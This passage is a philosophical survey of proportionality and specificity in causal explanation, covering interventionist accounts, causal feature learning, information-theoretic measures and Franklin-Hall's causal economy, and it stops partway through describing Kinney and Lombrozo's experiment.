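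Woodward also replaces (P) with (P*). Under (P*), when several explanations of the same explanandum make only true causal claims, we should prefer, other things being equal, those that "more fully represent or exhibit those patterns of dependence" that the explanandum really has. An explanation can go wrong by including a dependence that does not exist, which he calls falsity, or by leaving out one that does, which he calls omission. Proportionality is mainly about omission, which is why it comes in degrees.

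(P*) gives better results than (P) on the examples so far. "Scarlet" and "cyan" leave out how the bird responds to every other colour, so "red" and "not red" are better. Shapiro and Sober's function satisfies (P*) because it shows exactly how Y depends on X, and (P*) does not require a one-to-one match.

However, (P*) no longer favours "red" over a complete list of shades. If we add an equation that says which shades lead to pecking, the list captures the dependence just as fully. Hitchcock thinks this is how it should be. His explanation of the fallen picture has two parts:

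Weight = 32

Falls := g(Weight)

Here g is 1 for any weight over 20 pounds and 0 otherwise. The first line gives the actual weight, and the second shows how falling depends on weight. In Hitchcock's view, "32 pounds" seems too specific only if we expect a single phrase to convey both. He even prefers the exact weight, because it also helps to explain the picture's postage and whether one person can lift it, whereas the 20-pound threshold is specific to this hook.

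Woodward agrees that the two-part explanation is just as good, and that a model with several effects may need the finer variable. But if we want to explain only why the picture fell, he thinks we need no more detail than "more than 20 pounds". So (P*) permits the coarser variable but doesn't require it.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that this gives up on showing that higher-level explanations are better than physical ones, rather than merely good enough. The concession seems right for the picture, whether or not physics always explains more. Someone who knows both the picture's exact weight and the hook's limit understands the fall at least as well as someone who knows only that the picture was too heavy, but knowing the exact weight alone is not enough. Blanchard, who also defends interventionism against Franklin-Hall, is less sure that Shapiro and Sober's example should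 make us stop preferring "red" to the list of shades.

### Blanchard's defence

Woodward's reply is about type-level claims. If we want to explain one particular peck, and nobody fed or tickled the bird on that occasion, it isn't clear why we should mention food or tickling. Blanchard (2020) takes up this kind of case in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starting from the interventionist idea that we explain an event by identifying interventions that would have changed it.

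The explanation "red rather than not red" contains everything in "scarlet rather than cyan" and more. Changing the target to cyan makes it not red, so the first explanation already covers this intervention. It also covers changes to other non-red colors, such as green and blue, and implies that a change to crimson would have made no difference.

An intervention that sets Any to 0 must ensure that the target is not red and that nobody feeds or tickles the pigeon. Swapping the red target for a green one does not count, because it leaves the feeding and tickling to their usual causes. The swap would have made Any 0 on this occasion, but only because nobody happened to be feeding or tickling the pigeon. If we know only that Any was 1, somebody may have been tickling the pigeon, in which case swapping the target would not have prevented the peck. So the explanation in terms of Any leaves out the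 fact, included in the explanation in terms of Red, that changing the colour alone would have prevented the peck.

Blanchard concludes that exhaustiveness is valuable only across mutually exclusive alternatives. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, so it is better for one variable to cover both colors. There is no similar reason to include tickling in that variable, because a bird can be tickled while it sees scarlet.

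This removes the reason for preferring Any to Red, but we still need a reason to prefer Red. Blanchard argues that Any points to interventions that would have been useless. It suggests that stopping someone from tickling the pigeon might have prevented the peck, when nobody was tickling it. Under the principle he calls Specificity, if a variable combines one factor that we could have changed to prevent the outcome with others that we could not, it is better to cite the first factor alone. The principle does not favour "scarlet" over "red", because changing the target from any shade of red to a colour that is not red would have prevented the peck.

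The principle can also replace cohesion in Strevens's account. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed over 3 would have broken the window. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than "3.8 rather than 2", because the possible speeds exclude one another. But "she threw it faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off" is worse, because the throw and the bomb could both have happened, and there was no bomb to prevent. The same applies if we replace the bomb with a sonic boom, and we don't have to decide whether rocks and booms are similar in fundamental physics.

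It also fits what most people would say, that "hemlock" explains Socrates's death better than "some poison". He could have drunk both hemlock and arsenic, so "some poison" combines distinct factors, and removing arsenic he never drank would not have saved him.

One objection is that even "red" may combine distinct factors. The trainer could have held up a red tile or a red shirt, and whether the tile is red has nothing to do with whether the shirt is. Blanchard replies that "a red target" refers to the particular thing the trainer held up, so the explanation is that *this tile* was red. That seems right for the pigeon, but it is less clear what to say about a variable like the number of lions, since different lions could have made up the same number. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* mentions a similar worry, that many ordinary causes will turn out to combine distinct factors.

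### Which variables the replies allow

All these replies reject some variables before applying proportionality, but on different grounds. Woodward must be able to tell when two factors are distinct and when their pathways can break down separately. An experimenter can often find this out, for example by blindfolding the pigeon. Giving a general account of what makes two pathways different is harder.

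Blanchard makes only the weaker assumption that we know which possibilities exclude one another. This has consequences that some philosophers will dislike. For the pigeon that pecks at red and yellow targets, his principles favour "the target was red or yellow" over "the target was red", because a target cannot be both red all over and yellow all over. That seems acceptable, because a trainer could work out from "red or yellow" exactly which changes of colour would have prevented the peck, but could not do so from "red" alone.

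McDonald requires a variable's values to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility under consideration. This rules out a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan", unless those are the only colours the target could have been. If they are, the variable sorts targets in the same way as one with the values "red" and "not red", and using it loses nothing.

However, her two requirements alone do not rule out Any, because its values, "at least one of these" and "none of these", exclude one another and cover every possibility. She rules it out by also assuming that a variable stands for one kind of property of one object, such as the colour of a target. Being red is a property of the target and being tickled is a property of the bird, so they belong in different variables. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it is the kind of extra restriction on variables that Franklin-Hall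 said interventionists would need.

So Franklin-Hall is right that proportionality cannot pick out the best explanation from among all conceivable variables. But the restrictions it needs are fairly modest. None of these replies relies on a theory of natural properties, and anyone who builds a causal model has to decide which variables are distinct in any case. (Fang and Zhang have proposed a more formal solution.)

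A proposal from July 2026 makes the role of context explicit by defining a cause variable as proportional to an effect variable only relative to the context in which someone asks or answers a particular causal question. Its author draws support from causal feature learning, in which researchers use algorithms to construct coarse variables from detailed data, and argues that the relativised definition also deals with Franklin-Hall's objection.

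In McDonald's paint factory example, the context gives a good reason to ignore crimson. But people could also choose the context to suit the answer they want. For instance, someone could make "scarlet" look as good an explanation as "red" by ignoring crimson, even though the trainer had a crimson target in the other hand.

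## Computing and measuring proportionality

Once someone has settled which possibilities to consider, a computer can search for the proportional cause variable. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, gave a procedure for this, known as causal feature learning. They wanted to find out what it is about an image that causes a person, an animal or a machine to behave in a certain way, when the image consists of a great many pixels and nobody knows in advance which patterns matter. Given an effect Y and a set of detailed states x, such as images, the procedure is:

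1. Estimate P(Y | do(x)) for each state.
2. Put two states in the same group if and only if they give Y the same probabilities.
3. Treat the groups as the values of a new variable.

For Yablo's pigeon, the states might be hues. Every red hue makes the bird peck and no other hue does, so the procedure yields two groups, red and not red. The new variable always has determinate intervention effects, because all the states in a group have the same effect. It is also the coarsest such variable, because merging any two groups would combine states with different effects. In the crude model where the risk of heart disease is LDL minus HDL, the procedure would group patients by that difference, not by total cholesterol.

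The groups depend on the effect. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) simulated 100 neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar in an image made half the neurons fire in a pulse, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a steady rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images but sometimes fired in a rhythm of their own. From 10,000 images and the responses to them, an algorithm recovered four groups of images, those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. It also grouped the responses by which images made them likely, so the rhythm of the unresponsive neurons did not affect the groups. Sorting the responses by how similar they looked would have split each true group in two.

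To explain only the pulse, we need just two groups of images, those with a horizontal bar and those without. "Vertical bar" would be a bad variable. When an image has a vertical bar, the chance of a pulse is 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't, so adding a vertical bar is an ambiguous manipulation in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

The procedure can produce odd groups of values. In Shapiro and Sober's example, where Y := (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6, it merges 3 with 22, 4 with 21, and in general any x with 25 − x. The new variable is in effect the distance of X from 12.5. Merging these values loses no information about Y, but it is hard to see why the new variable would explain Y better than X does.

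### Saving experiments

Estimating the effect of every state is usually impossible because there are too many states. A black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Chalupka and colleagues therefore use observations to reduce the number of experiments needed. In their main example, a horizontal bar in an image makes some behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour but still predicts it, as a barometer predicts a storm, because a hidden factor both produces vertical bars and makes the behaviour more likely.

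Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden factor is present half the time and that the probability of the behaviour is

0.1 + 0.3 × Hidden + 0.5 × Horizontal

An observer will see the behaviour in 10 per cent of cases with no bars, 40 per cent with a vertical bar alone, 60 per cent with a horizontal bar alone and 90 per cent with both. But if an experimenter makes the images, the vertical bars no longer indicate the hidden factor. The probability of the behaviour is then 10 + 15 = 25 per cent without a horizontal bar and 75 per cent with one, whether or not there is a vertical bar. The images therefore fall into four groups by observed probability but only two by their effect on the behaviour. The experimenter can find these two by testing one image from each of the four groups and merging the groups that give the same result.

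Chalupka and colleagues prove that this shortcut works unless the probabilities coincide in special ways. Suppose both 0.3 and 0.5 in the formula were 0.4. The behaviour would then occur with half of the images that have only a vertical bar and half of those that have only a horizontal bar, so an observer would put them in one group. But making an image with only a vertical bar would produce the behaviour with probability 0.3, and making one with only a horizontal bar would produce it with probability 0.7. Exceptions like this have measure zero, which means roughly that someone who picked the probabilities at random from a continuous range would have no chance of hitting one. Kinney and Watson (2020) point out in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that this is reassuring only if picking at random is a sensible way to judge how common the exceptions are. Near misses also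 matter in practice, since a small sample won't distinguish 0.49 from 0.51.

One way to check the resulting variable is to use it, as Chalupka and colleagues did when they trained a program to change an image's effect on the behaviour while altering the image as little as possible. The program failed almost 40 per cent of the time at first, but only about 6 per cent after twenty rounds in which each round's results were added to its training data. It had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and leave the vertical bar alone.

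### Fang and Zhang's generalisation

Causal feature learning compares only variables that cover the same set of states, so it does not apply to Franklin-Hall's variable, which has only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" and leaves out most colours. Fang and Zhang remove this restriction in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* by redefining when one variable is finer than another. They count V as finer than W if every value of V is a more specific version of some value of W, and every value of W has a more specific version among the values of V. A variable is proportional to an effect if it has determinate intervention effects on that effect and no coarser variable does.

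Scarlet is a version of red and cyan is a version of not red, so "scarlet/cyan" is finer than "red/not red". Both variables have determinate effects on pecking, so "scarlet/cyan" is not proportional. "Scarlet/crimson" is not finer than "red/not red", because neither of its values is a version of not red. "Scarlet/not scarlet" is not finer either, because "not scarlet" covers more than "not red" does. It fails instead because "not scarlet" has no determinate effect on pecking. On this account, the main trouble with the variable is that "not scarlet" is too general, although people usually say that "scarlet" is too specific.

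The definition has the same two parts as Yablo's. Having a determinate intervention effect is the natural version of "enough" for probabilistic effects, and choosing the coarsest variable that has one corresponds to "required".

Fang and Zhang then argue that the proportional variable is the most informative one. They call X a determinate cause of Y if X has determinate effects on Y and at least two of its values have different effects. If X is a determinate cause of Y, so is every finer variable. Suppose that all red shades have one effect and all other shades have another. A variable that divides red, the other colours, or both into shades still has determinate effects, and it has at least one red value and one non-red value, whose effects differ. So "red/not red is a determinate cause of pecking" entails "scarlet/cyan is a determinate cause of pecking". The converse doesn't hold, because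 scarlet and cyan could differ in their effects even if crimson had the same effect as cyan. The same goes for explanations of single events. If the target's being red rather than not red explains the peck, it follows that its being scarlet rather than cyan does.

This is a neat answer to Franklin-Hall, but it applies only to claims that a variable matters that don't include an equation for how it matters. If we list every shade and say which ones make the bird peck, anyone who knows which shades are red can work out that "red/not red" is a determinate cause. So the argument gives no reason to prefer "red" to Hitchcock's kind of explanation, which gives the exact value along with the equation. Fang and Zhang accept that their conclusion holds only for certain kinds of statement.

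Fang and Zhang also criticise Blanchard for excluding tickling from the variable on the grounds that a bird can be tickled while it sees red. One can define the same variable as "red, or tickled without seeing red", and these alternatives exclude each other just as scarlet and crimson do. Fang and Zhang conclude that the answer depends on the chosen space of possibilities. If it includes tickling, they call the combined variable proportional, and if it includes only changes of colour, the question does not arise. The criticism seems fair, since whether alternatives exclude one another can depend on how we word them. But it does not affect Woodward's reason, because a blindfold separates the two pathways however we word the variable.

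### Measuring proportionality in bits

On these definitions, a variable is either proportional or not. To measure how proportional it is, several philosophers have used information theory, where entropy stands for uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The sum runs over the values of Y and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely shades have 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. Now suppose that someone sets X by intervention and we learn its value. The uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, is

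H(Y | X) = −Σ P(x) Σ P(y | do(x)) log₂ P(y | do(x))

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X, I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Calculating it with do(x), where X is set by intervention, excludes any information that comes from a common cause. For example, whether Cheryl eats a banana carries information about her migraines if we only observe her, but not if a coin flip decides whether she eats one.

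Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure proportionality and specificity as follows:

PROP = I(Y; X) / H(Y, X)

SPEC = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y, X), the uncertainty about both variables together, equals H(X) + H(Y | X). SPEC is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes, so it is 1 if the cause determines the effect. PROP is 1 only if the cause determines the effect and each value of the effect comes from just one value of the cause.

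Suppose that a trainer uses four shades equally often. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and maroon but not at cyan or green, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Three ways of describing the target give these results:

| Cause variable | H(X) | I(Y; X) | H(Y, X) | PROP | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red / not red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four shades | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scarlet / not scarlet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

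In the last row, a target that is not scarlet is maroon, cyan or green, so the bird pecks at it with probability 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The target is not scarlet three times in four, so H(Y | X) is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689. The mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311, and PROP is 0.311/1.5, or about 0.21.

So far the measure agrees with most people's judgement, but the 1/3 is an average over three shades and depends on how often the trainer uses each one. If scarlet has probability 0.7 and the other shades have 0.1 each, PROP for "scarlet/not scarlet" rises to about 0.39, although nothing about the bird has changed. The ranking can change too. If scarlet has probability 0.49, maroon 0.01, and cyan and green 0.25 each, "scarlet/not scarlet" scores 0.87 and the full list of shades only 0.64, because maroon, the shade that "scarlet/not scarlet" gets wrong, hardly ever comes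 up.

Gebharter and Eronen use the frequencies of the values before any intervention. This makes sense if we want to know how closely a variable corresponds to its effect in a particular population. It is less satisfactory as a guide to explanation, because "not scarlet" has no single effect on pecking and averaging hides this. Giving every shade the same probability would not help much, since the result would depend on how many shades we distinguish.

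The measure also does not reflect possibilities that a variable omits. If X's only values are scarlet and cyan, and they are equally likely, then H(Y), H(X) and I(Y; X) are all 1 bit, so PROP and SPEC are both 1. PROP is therefore open to the same objection from Franklin-Hall as Woodward's original condition (P), which Gebharter and Eronen designed PROP to capture. Anyone who uses these measures has to fix the range of possibilities first and compare only variables that cover it.

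### Specificity and the making of mRNA

Biologists and philosophers have long argued about whether genes have a special role in development. A cell makes messenger RNA (mRNA) when an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a stretch of DNA. The cell needs both the DNA and the polymerase to make mRNA, so both make a difference. A common view is that DNA is still the more specific cause, because changing its sequence changes exactly which mRNA the cell makes, whereas changing the polymerase has much cruder effects.

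*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues, 2015) proposes mutual information under intervention as a measure of specificity and applies it to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of mRNA production. It shows that a cause's specificity is not well defined until we assign probabilities to the cause's states.

An even simpler model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose there are four equally likely DNA sequences, each producing a different mRNA when the polymerase is active, and that there is no mRNA when it is inactive. If the polymerase is active half the time, setting the DNA gives 2 bits of information half the time and none otherwise, or 1 bit on average. Setting the polymerase also gives 1 bit, because it determines whether there is any mRNA, so the two causes are equally specific. If the polymerase is active 90 per cent of the time, the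 DNA gives 1.8 bits and the polymerase only 0.47, and the polymerase gives none in a cell where it is always active.

Alternative splicing makes the comparison harder. Cells can cut up a transcript and join the pieces in different ways, so one gene can yield several mRNAs. If a population has two equally common versions of a gene and its cells splice each in eight equally common ways, splicing gives 3 bits and the DNA gives 1. If we consider every sequence the gene could have had, the DNA gives far more. Griffiths and colleagues used their measure to assess attempts to single out genetic causes as more specific than mechanisms such as splicing, and identified several challenges for them. Weber (2017) argues in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that these challenges can be met. An explanation of the actual differences between the cells in a tissue should presumably use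 the variation found there, but that variation does not show what DNA could do in general.

"Specific" is also ambiguous. A cause can be specific because it offers a wide range of control over the effect, or because cause and effect match one to one, as when an antibody binds to only one antigen and that antigen to no other antibody. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, distinguishes these two concepts and argues that earlier measures mostly capture only one of them. Mutual information measures the range of control. A dial with eight settings and eight results has 3 bits of mutual information and a switch with two settings and two results has 1, although both match one to one.

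For one-to-one matching, Bourrat uses the variation of information, H(Y | X) + H(X | Y), which is zero for both the dial and the switch. It adds the uncertainty that remains about the effect when we know the cause to the uncertainty that remains about the cause when we know the effect. For the full list of four shades, this is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, because a peck does not reveal whether the target was scarlet or maroon. Dividing by H(Y, X) to adjust for the number of possibilities gives 0.5, and subtracting this from 1 gives PROP. PROP and Bourrat's adjusted measure therefore contain the same information.

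### Does proportionality make higher-level causes autonomous?

List and Menzies used proportionality to argue that an intention can cause a movement when the underlying brain state does not. Gebharter and Eronen agree that a higher-level cause can be more proportional than the lower-level state that realises it, and that only empirical research can show when this is so. Which cause is more proportional depends partly on the effect. If a bird pecks a different key for each of the four shades, PROP is 1 for the full list of shades and 0.5 for "red/not red".

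List and Menzies also expect higher-level causes to be more proportional in most cases, because the details of how a mental state is realised usually make no difference. Gebharter and Eronen doubt this. If one mental state causes another with probability 0.7 when realised by one brain state and 0.69 when realised by a different one, the details make a difference. Such small differences are probably very common, given how many causes interact in a brain. The higher-level cause can still be more proportional despite them, but this is not guaranteed.

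Their main argument is that proportionality is the wrong thing to measure. PROP treats cause and effect symmetrically, since it depends as much on what can be inferred about the cause from the effect as on what can be inferred about the effect from the cause. Causal power runs only from cause to effect, so they measure it by SPEC. A higher-level cause can never have a higher SPEC than the state that realises it. The exact shade of a target determines whether it is red, so anyone who can set the shade has at least as much control over the pecking as someone who can only set whether the target is red.

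The two measures can disagree. Suppose a less reliable pigeon pecks at scarlet with probability 0.9, at maroon with probability 0.7, and never at cyan or green, and that the four shades are equally likely. PROP is 0.45 for "red/not red" and 0.27 for the full list of shades, so "red/not red" is more proportional. SPEC is 0.63 for "red/not red" and 0.65 for the full list, so the list is more specific. If we know the shade, we already know whether the target is red, and we can predict pecking better than if we knew only that it was red.

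Gebharter and Eronen conclude that higher-level causes have no causal power beyond that of their realisers. They also conclude that higher-level explanations can be as good as lower-level ones but no better, if explanations are judged by how many what-if questions they answer. They set aside practical advantages, such as being easier to understand or compute.

The inequality behind this argument holds whenever one variable fixes another, so it refutes the view that being red gives a target some influence that its shade lacks. List and Menzies make a different claim, that a realiser which isn't proportional is not a cause at all. Against this, Gebharter and Eronen point out that proportionality comes in degrees and that the difference in PROP between two variables can be as small as one likes. It would be arbitrary to call one variable a cause but not the other because of such a small difference.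 This is a good reason to treat proportionality as a virtue of explanations rather than a condition on causation.

They also hold that Woodward's revised condition, (P*), replaces proportionality with specificity. The four-shade example partly supports this, since the full list of shades gets as high a rating as "red/not red" under both SPEC and (P*). But (P*) penalises "scarlet/cyan" for leaving out other colours, and SPEC does not.

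Gebharter and Eronen prove that the coarser variable never carries more information. For example, someone who learns the exact shade of a target can predict the peck at least as well as someone who learns only that it is red. Fang and Zhang call the coarser variable more informative in a different sense, because learning that the difference between red and other colours matters lets someone answer more questions than learning only that the difference between scarlet and cyan matters.

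### Limited data and nearly equal effects

Estimated effects are almost never exactly equal, so a procedure that groups only states with identical effects may group nothing. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the new variables may turn out to be barely coarser than the original ones, if at all. Their algorithm first sorts the states into more groups than it should need, then merges groups with similar effects, using a threshold for how far two probability distributions may differ. They recommend merging by hand when only a few groups are left.

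If we treat effects as equal whenever they fall within some threshold of each other, there may no longer be a single coarsest variable with (nearly) determinate effects. Suppose a bird pecks at three shades with probabilities 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, and the threshold is 0.05. The first shade then matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third, so we could group the middle shade with either of its neighbours.

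The amount of data limits how small the threshold can usefully be. To distinguish probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69 with any confidence, an experimenter needs about 17,000 trials of each state, which makes the difference twice its standard error. Small samples also distort the information measures. If a trainer shows a bird forty shades once each and the bird pecks at random, every shade in the data has exactly one outcome, so the estimated SPEC is 1 although the true value is 0.

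Kinney and Watson object to exact grouping even with perfect data. In their example, smoking Marlboros gives a person a 2.6 per cent chance of dying before fifty, smoking other brands 2.4 per cent, and not smoking 0.1 per cent. For most purposes "smoker" and "non-smoker" would do, but causal feature learning also separates Marlboro smokers from other smokers. It makes the opposite mistake with effects, merging dying before fifty with living past ninety because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely in each of the three groups.

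One proposal is to group causes and effects by what matters to someone making a decision. In a smoking example, each combination of smoking habit and age at death has a score for how good it is. The average score is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for Marlboros and 1,729 for other brands. The method separates the best option from all the others, so it groups Marlboros with other brands. It also separates early death from a long life, because people value them differently.

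This suits someone deciding whether to smoke, but is less suitable for explaining why people die when they do, because the method groups all the inferior options together however much their effects differ. For example, if drinking arsenic were also an option, the method would group it with smoking.

Other methods keep the focus on the effect. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) describes how to compress a cause variable while retaining its control over the effect. If the compressed variable must retain all of that control and is allowed exactly as many values as there are groups in causal feature learning, the two methods give the same groups. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the grouping procedure to cover both discrete data and continuous data, where exact matches are even less likely. Whichever method researchers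 use to explain an outcome, they should report the tolerance and the range of effects within each group. Readers can then see that "red" stands for pecking probabilities between, say, 0.82 and 0.90, and judge whether the difference matters for their question.

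## Deciding when lower-level detail can be left out

If we already know that a target is red, learning its exact shade tells us nothing more about whether the pigeon will peck. Woodward turns this observation into a general condition for leaving detail out. Finer variables Y are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome E, given coarser variables X, if:

1. Some intervention on X changes E.
2. Some intervention on Y changes E.
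3. Once an intervention has fixed X, no further intervention on Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

The second clause excludes variables that never mattered. When X simply groups the values of Y, as "red" groups shades, the third clause means interventions on X have determinate effects on E.

Temperature is the standard example. For a fixed amount of gas in a rigid container, the pressure depends on the temperature, which is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. If a gas had only four molecules, with energies of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, changing these to 2, 2, 3 and 3 would keep the average at 2.5, so the temperature and pressure would stay the same. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and it takes six numbers to give the position and momentum of each one, but we can explain the pressure with a few variables. We can't explain everything about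 a gas this way, because we need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat it takes to warm one by a degree.

Philosophers have often defended higher-level explanations on the grounds that one higher-level state can take many lower-level forms, which they call multiple realisability. Ross describes how some have inferred that higher-level explanations are objectively superior, because lower-level descriptions split a single pattern into many. But multiple realisability requires only that some different lower-level states realise the same higher-level state, whereas conditional irrelevance also requires that the differences between them never affect the outcome. Total cholesterol, for example, is multiply realisable, but we cannot leave out how much of it is LDL or HDL, because the risk of heart disease depends on the mix.

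Even for a gas, conditional irrelevance is not quite exact. If every molecule were moving straight back and forth between the same two walls, there would be no pressure on the other walls, whatever the temperature. Such states have measure zero, and Woodward thinks we can safely ignore them. In other cases, the detail may be irrelevant only within the range of values likely to occur. Practical concerns partly determine how much inaccuracy to accept, although the rarity and size of the exceptions are objective facts.

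Lower-level detail can often be left out because what happens at one scale of length, time and energy is often largely independent of the details at others. Without this independence, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer, a situation the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call "model chaos". Psychology is probably an intermediate case. Woodward expects some facts about the brain to affect behaviour even when we hold a person's psychological state fixed, and he thinks an explanation that includes both those facts and the psychological state is then better. Such a model can avoid the problems of mixing levels if the added variable is distinct from the psychological ones. For example, the amount of alcohol in someone's blood can vary while their intention stays the same.

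### Would physics always explain more?

If a good explanation lets us answer many what-if questions, physics may always seem to provide the best one. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall illustrates this problem with the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares on a white background. Most people see grey smudges where the white lines cross. On the textbook account, each light receptor in the eye excites the nerve cell next to it and inhibits that cell's neighbours. A cell at a crossing has brightly lit neighbours on four sides instead of two, so it fires less and the crossing looks grey.

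This explanation leaves out how the cells work inside. A physical account of them would also let us work out what people would see if something disrupted the cells, so it seems to be the better explanation by Woodward's standard. Weslake argues more generally that if everything is physical, every what-if question about temperatures or stock prices corresponds to a question about particles, and a complete physics implies the answer.

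Woodward replies that implying an answer is not the same as giving one. To explain something, we have to show what it depends on, for instance by writing down the equations and deriving the outcome. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, which is the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials when they are cold enough. Feynman had helped to create the theory that describes electrons, and superconductivity presumably follows from that theory. But nobody could explain it until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed what it depends on. Mathematicians similarly distinguish knowing that a proof exists from having one.

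This describes well what scientists are trying to achieve, but it doesn't answer Weslake and Franklin-Hall's question, which is about someone who *could* do the calculations. Woodward's other reply does answer it. Anyone who derived the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules would find that most of the details make no difference, and could then leave them out. The behaviour of gases would be implicit in physics even if there were model chaos, so the fact that it is implicit doesn't show whether the details matter.

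Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation would be no worse than the lower-level one for someone with unlimited powers of calculation. On his account, therefore, whether we can leave out detail is an objective matter, since it depends on whether the detail makes a difference, but our reasons for preferring to leave it out are practical. We prefer the explanation in terms of temperature because it is the one we can produce and follow.

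Weslake makes the stronger claim that higher-level explanations can be better because they also apply to physically impossible systems. The ideal gas law, for example, would still hold if molecules obeyed Newton's laws instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward answers that it would also hold if little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, which hardly makes it a better explanation of real gases. What matters is that the actual laws have the general features from which the gas law follows. That seems right, but then nothing makes the higher-level explanation better than the lower-level one.

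### Stability and the two flocks

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. The textbook explanation of the Hermann grid, for example, works only while the cells function normally. Other things being equal, stable relationships are more useful because we can rely on them in more circumstances.

However, the coarsest variable that works in one set of conditions may not work in another. Suppose a trainer has two flocks of pigeons and uses four shades:

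| Shade | First flock | Second flock |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks |
| Maroon | Pecks | Doesn't peck |
| Cyan | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |
| Green | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |

If we use "red/not red" to predict pecking, we get all four shades right for the first flock but only three for the second, because the second flock ignores maroon. With "scarlet/not scarlet", we get three right for the first flock and all four for the second. The coarsest variable that is adequate for both flocks has three values: scarlet, maroon and not red. Two shades can share a value only if each flock responds the same way to both. Cyan and green meet this condition, but maroon needs its own value because the second flock pecks at scarlet but not maroon, and the first pecks at maroon but not green.

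A bird pecks if the target is scarlet, or if it is maroon and the bird belongs to the first flock. This rule holds for both flocks, but it needs a finer colour variable and a second variable for the flock. Birds in both flocks also peck at scarlet targets and not at targets that aren't red. That claim is simpler and just as stable, but it doesn't cover maroon targets.

We can't identify the coarsest adequate variable until we have said which conditions it has to cover. The same problem arises when one cause has several effects, as when a picture's weight affects both whether it falls and whether someone can lift it. In his reply to *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward suggests judging the level of detail for whole families of variables. The temperature, pressure and volume of a gas form such a family, because we can explain each in terms of the others without describing any of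 them in finer detail.

### Causal economy

Franklin-Hall proposes a different way to balance abstraction against stability. On her account, the best explanation of an event has the highest ratio of delivery to cost. An explanation has a higher cost if it rules out more ways the world might have been. To measure delivery, we consider nearby situations, which differ from the actual one by a limited number of small physical changes. Delivery is the number of these situations in which the event happens once we make sure the cited causes are present, minus the number in which it happens without this step.

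Her example is a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens in 40 of 100 nearby situations. If someone places the ball somewhere inside the rim, it happens in 95, so an explanation that cites this delivers 55. If we specify the exact starting position, it happens in 96, so that explanation delivers 56, but it also costs much more. If the costs are 1 and 10, the ratios of delivery to cost are 55 and 5.6, so the less detailed explanation is better.

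The account also gives a reason to cite the cigarette that started a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, although both are difference-makers. Oxygen is present in almost every nearby situation, so guaranteeing its presence would hardly increase the number of those situations in which a fire starts.

Stability here means how secure the event is, whereas Woodward's notion concerns how widely a relationship holds. Suppose the trainer could easily have picked a bird from the other flock. Making sure that the target is red guarantees a peck only from a bird in the first flock. Making sure that it is scarlet guarantees a peck from a bird in either flock, but requires more information. Which explanation is better depends on how we weigh cost (the amount of information) against delivery (how secure the event is made), and Franklin-Hall does not say how to weigh them. She accepts that the weights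 may depend on our interests and mental abilities, but points out that a little information sometimes secures an event in many circumstances, and that this is a fact about the world.

Relying on a ratio of delivery to cost is also risky, because a very vague statement with a cost of 0.1 and a delivery of 10 would score 100 and beat both explanations of the ball. Franklin-Hall admits that her measure can favour a backup cause over the actual one if the backup would have worked in a wider range of circumstances. It therefore seems best to identify the actual cause first and use causal economy only to decide how to describe it. She set out to show that abstract explanations can be best on more than practical grounds, but she has only partly succeeded if the weights depend on us.

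### Which level of detail people prefer

In *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, Kinney and Lombrozo tested how people balance detail against brevity. Participants read about experiments on an invented mushroom, fly or rock. In the mushroom version, 1 per cent of mushrooms planted in low-mineral soil had bumpy stems. In high-mineral soil with low sodium, 70 per cent did. In high-mineral soil with high sodium, the figure was 70, 85 or 98 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

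Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include each claim in a summary of the results. The short claim was that planting the mushrooms in high-mineral soil causes bumpy stems. The detailed claims also specified the sodium level. Other participants read a version in which the extra detail was a background condition, namely whether the mushrooms got salt water or fresh water.

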